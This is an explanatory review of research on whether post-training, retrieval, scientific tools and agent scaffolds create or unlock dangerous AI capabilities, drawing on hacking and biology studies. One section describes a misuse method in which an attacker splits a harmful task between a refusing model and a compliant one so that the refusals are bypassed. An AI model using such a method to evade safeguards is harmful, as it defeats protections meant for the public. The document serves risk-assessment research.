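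Filtering can still be useful when the developer controls which documents the deployed model can read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. Users of an open-weight model choose the documents themselves, so filtering mainly hinders those who can't get the hazardous papers or wouldn't know which ones to look for.

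## Does post-training create capabilities or bring out existing ones?

Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking than K3 through later training alone, even though Moonshot had removed the security material. K3 may already have had most of the skill but used it unreliably, or the later training may have built something new. If post-training can only bring out what pretraining put in, sampling a base model many times would show what models trained from it will be able to do, and those models would lack any skill left out of pretraining. Neither holds if post-training can build new skills.

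### Learning from checked attempts

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

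Finally, it adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns only from its own attempts, without being shown a worked solution.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average and every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This is the main reason to expect that training mostly raises the odds of solutions the model already produces fairly often.

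Training on one problem can change how the model handles others. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will complete about one attempt in 170,000. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete 35% of attempts. Whether that is a new capability depends partly on how "capability" is defined. The base model's chance was never zero, but a tester who ran 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have seen no success.

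### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training by pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If training only raises the odds of solutions the base model can already produce, the base model should catch up as k grows. For maths they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. They also tested programming and problems with images.

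The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them. In one controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems. On problems it had not trained on, its success rate with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, a base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

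According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses are concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. A plausible explanation is that correct solutions to these problems seldom appear in the small groups of attempts made during training, so training rarely reinforces them and makes the model's other approaches more likely.

Two smaller results also suggest that the ability was already there. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much maths.

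### Better sampling from the base model

If training only makes a model favour its own most likely solutions, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

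Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. The model writes a block of text. The method then picks a random point in the answer so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats this ten times per block. The method needs no training and no answer checker, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

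On a standard set of maths problems, power sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-learning version scored 53.7%, though its reinforcement learning had covered only maths. A standard low-temperature setting, which makes the model favour likelier tokens at each step, was enough to raise the maths score to 69.0%.

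*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling did much worse on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 23.1%, while power sampling left it at 9.6%. On the 2025 AIME, power sampling achieved about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but when the two models' top choices for the next token differed, about 4% of the time, the program used the trained model's choice. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training across four years of AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that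 word by a fixed rule cut the base model's success rate by more than half. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, which could not be determined from the base model's probabilities.

Even so, the base and trained models tied at about 61% with 256 attempts. The base model could make the right sequence of choices on about as many problems, but far less often. Power sampling's failure shows that a clever method can fail to draw out a skill that is within a model's reach.

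### Tasks the base model never solves

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured pattern on a tape. A model had to write each factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen any solutions in pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

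Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help, because there were no successes to reinforce. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved all the test problems.

This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more likely, at least within any budget a tester would use. The model did start with some useful abilities, since it could write programs that passed some of the tests. On a separate set of programming tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of the tasks they had practised, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

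ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a model with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. According to Sun and colleagues, this extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 27 billion weights that writes machine-checkable descriptions of what a program should do. Out of about 300 problems, the model solved 33 within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning and one only before it, a difference far too large to be luck. But the gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the earlier model might have caught up further with more attempts.

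The result seems to depend on whether the model already has the component skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had these skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and they outperformed their earlier versions even when both were allowed many attempts. When models lacked the skills, their earlier versions caught up by 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from training every puzzle that needed one pattern of operations, and the model learned to use that pattern anyway. The base model could already write the pattern but very rarely did so on puzzles that needed it.

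*Composition-RL* (2026) extends this to larger models. Training a model with 30 billion weights on problems joined in pairs raised its average success rate on problems joined in threes from 58.5% to 78.4%. This shows that the skill carries over to longer chains, but a higher average doesn't show that the base model lacked the skill.

Tasks with tools are more like hacking, because the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight model a search tool and 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved five questions after reinforcement learning that it hadn't solved before, and failed one that it had. Zhai and colleagues consider this a real expansion, but the numbers are too small to be sure, because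 a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if training made no difference. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence. The trained models beat the base models at every k tested, on several kinds of task, but their individual moves were no better. On a programming task, the trained model made the better next move in only 46.8% of situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it made the better move 67.3% of the time and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the base model. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the models had only a few turns.

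Recovering from mistakes is probably very useful in hacking, where most things an attacker tries don't work. This fits Irregular's view that K3 was weak because it was unreliable over long tasks. If so, post-training could make a model much more dangerous without teaching it anything about security.

Training on a stronger model's solutions can also give a model abilities it lacked. Across five model settings, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then trained the models on a small number of a stronger model's worked solutions to problems at the edge of each model's ability. After more reinforcement learning, the share was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems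 a model could solve. In both cases, some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model.

### Right answers by luck

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Luck probably helps base models more than post-trained ones, because their answers vary more. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by the base model, and 8.0 after post-training.

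To check whether correct answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On school maths, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model for four. They also removed the AIME problems whose answers a model could sometimes guess without reasoning. On the remaining 18 of 30 problems, the base model still caught up with the trained model.

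Six problems are too few to settle the matter for the AIME. The programming results showed the same pattern and are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, the coding models had already received some post-training before the reinforcement learning began. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning added little to the skill they already had, but can't show that this skill came from pretraining alone.

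For dangerous capabilities, the objection matters less anyway. If a model finds a working exploit through faulty reasoning, the exploit still works.

### From small models to the frontier

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 80 times as many. The training was also narrow. Yue and colleagues' controlled run used 2,000 maths problems, whereas Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and tasks with many turns might do more, and most of the later experiments with these changes suggest that they do.

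A larger base model has more component skills that post-training could combine into new capabilities, but it also already solves more problems occasionally, so more of the improvement could come from making those successes more frequent. Frontier post-training probably does both, and the Yue result shouldn't be treated as a limit on it. Moonshot's own test can't separate the two effects because it allowed only three attempts per task, and nobody has reported how K3 would score with 300.

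### The origin of Mythos's hacking skill

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill was a "downstream consequence" of general improvements. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

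Two successes in several hundred look like a rare ability that later became reliable. Another test is harder to interpret that way. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets. Because Opus 4.6 had no successes, we can't tell whether it had a tiny chance of succeeding or none. The improvement could also have come from pretraining as well as post-training, because the two are different models.

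The account is plausible because exploiting a flaw combines reading code, testing guesses and recovering from failures, and the smaller experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills in this way. The Mythos results also support the claim about where the ability came from, since it appeared with new weights while Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches for flaws.

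They reveal much less about which part of the training was responsible. "Not explicitly" does not rule out articles about exploits in the pretraining data, or coding exercises that happen to involve security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, goes further than Carlini and colleagues did by claiming that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The difference matters because Moonshot found security tasks in its own reinforcement learning when it looked for the cause of K3's growing skill.

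Outsiders can't check what was in the training data. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the later Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Carlini and colleagues did make some of their other claims checkable. For certain flaws that they could not yet describe publicly, they published a hash of the description, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that readers can later confirm that the description existed at the time.

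Anthropic could test its account because it has snapshots of Mythos Preview from different points in training. It could run an early snapshot several hundred times on the Firefox flaws, with just enough extra training to use the tools, and see whether any exploits work. That would show how much of the skill existed before reinforcement learning. To learn whether general improvements were enough to produce the skill, it would also have to train a comparable model without the security material, which would cost far more.

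## What do search, outside tools and other models add?

A deployed system can also draw on facts and skills that are not in the model's weights. A search engine supplies pages the model never saw in training, and a specialised program can predict how a protein folds.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model and adding it to the prompt. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs did better in a trial that ended after the model's training. The model writes a search query, and a search program returns a list of pages. The scaffold fetches the most promising ones, shortens them and puts them in the prompt with the doctor's question. The model then answers using that text.

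*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that shortens pages with a simple program instead of a language model, partly because language models' summaries often contain invented claims. For private collections, many systems search by meaning instead of by keyword. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It also turns the query into a list, and the system fetches the passages whose lists are closest to it.

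Retrieval can supply a missing fact but not the ability to use it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, could answer biology questions when the abstract was in the prompt. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. It scored the agents' choices on 20 such decisions against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory did. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting the earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they rarely chose the right next experiment. The scores may be somewhat harsh, since a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one.

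### Agents with scientific software

Two systems from 2023 showed what tools could add in chemistry. *ChemCrow* (2023) connected a language model to 18 tools, including literature search, programs that analyse molecules and reactions, and a robotic laboratory. On a 10-point scale, experts rated its work 4.4 points higher than that of GPT-4 alone. Coscientist combined several language models with web search, document reading and the ability to run code. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), the system designed, planned and carried out experiments such as a synthesis of ibuprofen.

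Many newer tools are themselves AI models, trained on biological data to predict a protein's shape or propose changes to it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a count of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019. Using them normally takes expertise, because someone has to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its output.

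Lee and colleagues tested whether seven language-model agents could select and operate specialised tools. When a question described what a tool should do, many of the agents named a suitable one about 80% of the time. They did worse when the question described a biological goal and they had to work out what kind of tool it required. They could also operate two specialised tools, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Adding more biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help.

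In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) divided the redesign of a viral protein into eight steps and ran each of 15 models ten times on each step. They withheld the details of the protein and made nothing in a laboratory. Seven models refused everything. The two best, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, got perfect scores every time on finding the protein's structure, preparing the file and choosing the two tools. But on devising a design strategy, Claude got a perfect score in only two of ten runs and Gemini in only three, and no other model ever did.

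Cai and colleagues estimate a model's success rate on the whole workflow by multiplying its rates on the eight steps. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives:

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The researchers helped the models get even this result by installing the software in advance and supplying correct answers from earlier steps where the model needed them. But both models are well behind the current frontier.

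Eleven human experts tried three of the tasks without AI. They averaged 0.86 out of 1 at running the design software, the same as Claude Sonnet 4. They did worse than the two best models at choosing among finished designs (0.70, against 0.90 and 0.92) and at writing a plan (0.55, against 0.88 for both), though they had only an hour for the plan. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on another set of biological tasks, also reports that models match or exceed experts on some of those tasks.

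None of these results show how much the tools add, because that requires running the same models without them. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 15 models on 30 hazardous protein-design tasks. It scored each proposed change against published laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make the proteins. A score of 0 means the change is no more hazardous than the average measured change, and a score of 1 means it is one standard deviation more hazardous than that average.

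Without tools, the models averaged 0.36. With six biological tools and up to four rounds of revision, they averaged 0.48. The share of proposals in the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random picks. The models therefore reached about three quarters of the final score without tools. Some of the remaining quarter may come from the extra rounds rather than the tools, because the comparison meant to separate the two effects was too noisy to use. The measurements are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although Wang and colleagues argue that the models weren't just reciting known results.

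The tools helped only when they measured something relevant. In one task, a tool's scores were strongly negatively correlated with the laboratory results, and two models made clearly worse proposals after consulting the tools, though most models still improved there.

### Novices with AI and novices with a search engine

People are part of a deployed system too, and two controlled trials measured what AI adds for a novice who already has the web.

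*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use the web for every problem, and for some they could also use several leading models from 2025. AI raised their accuracy about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

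With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Adding a component can therefore make a system worse, in this case probably because the novices didn't know when to trust the model.

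AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. All of the novices had been given the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source, which these novices already had. This is only a guess, because the task's instructions left out a required section and some models refused to help.

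The second trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the web alone or the web plus AI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model how a virologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many novices completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

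The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate decrease in the chance of success and a large increase. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

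The result is striking because, as METR points out, o3, one of the models available to the AI group, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily put into words. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models, and an even poorer one to what they could do with the specialised tools, which it didn't include.

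### Splitting a task between two models

The outside component can also be another language model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complies. Many harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the easy part to the weaker model and the hard part to the capable one, which doesn't refuse because the request it receives is harmless.

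In the main experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 2% of the time. Splitting the task between them raised the success rate to 43%, the largest gain of any pair. Splitting was not enough by itself, because when one model did both parts, Llama reached only 3% and Opus stayed at zero. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. In another experiment on hacking programs, the weaker model devised the split itself, and the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, while its better member managed 11% alone.

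A language model wrote the test problems and another judged the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason for giving their novices several models, but no group in their trial had only one, so they can't say what combining models added.

Claude 3 Opus failed because it refused, and it could probably have written the whole program otherwise, so the 43% also doesn't show a new ability. It shows that one model's refusals offer little protection when another model will finish the job. In some areas, an attacker may need only one model. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, the model with the highest score without tools refused none of the tasks.

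### Testing the parts and testing the whole

With scientific software, each component can lack an ability outright. A protein-design program can't read the literature or decide what to design, and a language model may be unable to do the program's calculations. Suppose a task needs a set of skills N, the model has the skills M and the tool has the skills T. The system can have everything it needs when

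N ⊆ M ∪ T

even though neither M nor T contains all of N. The model must also be able to operate the tool, so M has to include that skill. Safety engineers call a property that belongs only to the whole an emergent property. It also turns up in hacking, where a toolkit called Incalmo turns a model's general instructions into working network commands.

A model and a tool that are each harmless alone could be dangerous together, and testing them separately would miss this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends evaluating the two in combination. This takes a lot of work, because 15 models and 1,100 tools make 16,500 pairs, not counting systems with several tools, and each new release adds more.

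Someone who thinks that danger is settled in training could reasonably reply that the tools were already available, but few people could use them until capable language models came along. On this view, the danger comes from the model because the model is what changed. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point, that AI can lower the barriers to misuse without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need.

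The results from *ABLE* partly support the reply. Models' average scores for running the same design software with the same instructions ranged from 0 to 0.86, as the ranking claim predicts. But some of the low scores had little to do with biology. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 because it often stopped before doing the work, and it averaged 0.97 in the runs where it didn't stop early. Kimi K2's average likewise rose from 0.48 to 0.96 when the runs it stopped early were excluded. A scaffold that restarted the abandoned runs might have closed most of the gap.

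The reply also depends on language models being the newest part of the system. The protein software is older, but the next addition may be a better protein tool, which people could connect to models already in use. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, models that scored well without tools tended to gain less from them, and Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing. Some of this pattern is due to chance, since a model with an unluckily low first score will usually do better on the next test. Wang and colleagues think the stronger models were already close to the best performance possible with the information these tools provide. If they are right, better tools would make those models more dangerous without any change to their weights.

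## How much does an agent scaffold change what a fixed model can do?

An agent scaffold determines which tools a model can use, when the model runs, what text it receives each time and when the work stops. Two scaffolds with the same tools can therefore get different results from the same model. Published estimates of the difference range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

### The main designs

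The simplest scaffold is the loop from the bug-fixing example, which researchers call ReAct, short for "reason and act". In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, runs the loop in about 100 lines of code, with a command line as its only tool.

In a bare loop, the model plans, acts and checks its work in one lengthening conversation, and it may drift from the goal. A planner-then-executor scaffold separates planning from acting. In Starace's version, the model first writes a plan without access to tools, then receives that plan in a fresh query and carries it out. This can keep the model working toward the goal, but a bad plan does more damage because the executor has instructions to follow it.

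A planner-actor-rater scaffold adds a check after the actor produces an answer. It prompts the model again to judge whether the answer is right and in the required format. If it isn't, the planner revises the plan. METR's Triframe scaffold instead checks before each action. One query produces advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. The same weights can play all these roles, with a different prompt for each.

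Claude Code's main loop can also start sub-agents to search a large body of code or plan the next steps. Each sub-agent is a separate conversation with its own instructions, so the main conversation needs to hold only what the sub-agent found, not every file it read.

Some scaffolds, such as Codex, also summarise the history when it gets too long. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so a run ends when the history no longer fits. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which better management of the history nearly doubled a small model's score when it could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time.

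Scaffolds also contain many small rules, such as time limits on commands. These rules get less attention than planners and raters, but they may account for some of the largest differences between scaffolds.

### Improvements measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure what such additions are worth. They wanted to compare improvements on different benchmarks, so they converted each one into the extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores higher once someone adds a technique, and that reaching the higher score without the technique would take training computation C′. Then:

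compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that has the model try several ways of continuing a task, test its code, reflect on what failed, and continue with the most promising attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. They estimate that training took about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so the gain from LATS on this test was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. However, LATS is expensive to run. It explores up to eight levels with five options at each and queries the model twice per option, for up to 80 queries instead of one.

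"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the techniques it reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives a range of 5 to 20 times for some techniques, at less than 1% of the cost of training. That cost includes any fine-tuning a technique needs, but not the labour of developing it or the extra computation at run time, which in some cases was about 100 times the usual amount.

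The individual figures are shaky. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For LATS on a question-answering benchmark, they estimated a gain equivalent to about 400 times the training compute, which they call very uncertain. They drew a line through two data points and assumed that ten times the compute adds 15 points, so the 39 points LATS added would take 10^(39/15) times as much. The measure also gives huge values wherever extra training barely helps, because even a small improvement then equals a huge increase in compute. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to test it on benchmarks that suit it.

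The measure works especially poorly for agent scaffolds. A bare model can't run code or browse the web, so on many agent tasks no amount of training would bring it to the scaffolded model's score, and the ratio is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues could estimate it for only one of the scaffolds they reviewed. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis as part of risk-assessment work at SaferAI, concluded that there was too little data to tell how fast these gains grow over time without new experiments. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing scaffolds with one another instead, and several researchers did so in 2026.

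### The same model in different scaffolds

In Starace's experiment, which produced the 28-point gap, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder tasks with a ReAct scaffold, 82% with planner-then-executor and 84% with planner-actor-rater. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools and scored less than two points apart, so the difference in tools could account for much of the gap.

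The same comparison came out very differently for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, which scored 51% with planner-actor-rater and 24% with planner-then-executor. Unequal tools can't explain that gap. On the easier tasks, planner-then-executor roughly halved Haiku's score compared with ReAct. Perhaps Haiku wrote poor plans and then followed them, though Starace didn't establish the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, did best with planner-then-executor, scoring 86% on the harder tasks, 11 points more than with planner-actor-rater.

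On the easy tasks, stronger models depended less on the scaffold. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. This pattern did not hold on the harder tasks, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively.

Two other features of the experiment limit its conclusions. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a model that reasons before it acts may gain less from a separate planner. Also, 348 of the 6,255 planned attempts, all with Anthropic models, didn't finish. Most failed because of a software fault that occurred after the scaffold had dropped earlier web pages from the conversation. That happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions. Leaving out the unfinished attempts may therefore make the two more elaborate scaffolds look better than they are, while counting those attempts as failures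 probably makes the scaffolds look worse than they are.

In February 2026, METR tested whether well-known commercial harnesses beat its own scaffolds. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5 in both. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

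One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to answer. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed its result. The comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for the two products, and METR thinks small changes to how it ran them might improve their results somewhat.

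Liu and Han measured how much a score changes when the same system is run again, which most comparisons leave out. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by hidden tests. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

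There were exceptions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue after its output hits the length limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

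Older results on SWE-bench Verified show larger differences. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected published scores for the same models in several scaffolds:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
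| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (Anthropic's own) | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) | 4.1 |

Guo and colleagues point out that these comparisons are not controlled. The lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet score is dated June 2024, before the October version of the model that some of the other entries used. Without that score, the range for the model falls from 20 points to less than five. The setting for how much a model reasons also changes Opus 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent by 2.4 points. The differences are smaller for the later models, which may need less help, but a scaffold also has less room to improve the score of a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks.

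### Five scaffolds on hacking challenges

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for hacking, using 33 challenges from the Cybench benchmark in which the goal is to recover a hidden string of text. Every scaffold ran alias2-mini, a mid-range model from the lead author's company, Alias Robotics. Scaffolds based on Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 challenges, two others solved 10 each, and CAI solved 7. CAI limits each run to $10 and 100 turns, so its low score may partly reflect a smaller budget.

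Four of the scaffolds solved 17 different challenges between them. When the four ran at the same time and shared notes in a file, they solved 19. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that combining different scaffolds works best.

The evidence for that is thin. The researchers ran each scaffold only once per challenge. In a separate test with somewhat different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 challenges when it had three attempts at each, so four scaffolds may have helped mainly by providing four attempts. Sharing notes can't explain most of the new successes, since three of the five that the researchers list belong to CAI, which neither read nor wrote notes. The paper's figures also conflict, since an appendix lists 19 challenges solved by CAI alone instead of 7.

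### Poor scaffolds and adequate ones

One hypothesis that would reconcile most of these findings is that replacing a poor scaffold with an adequate one greatly improves a model's results, while elaborating the scaffold further adds little.

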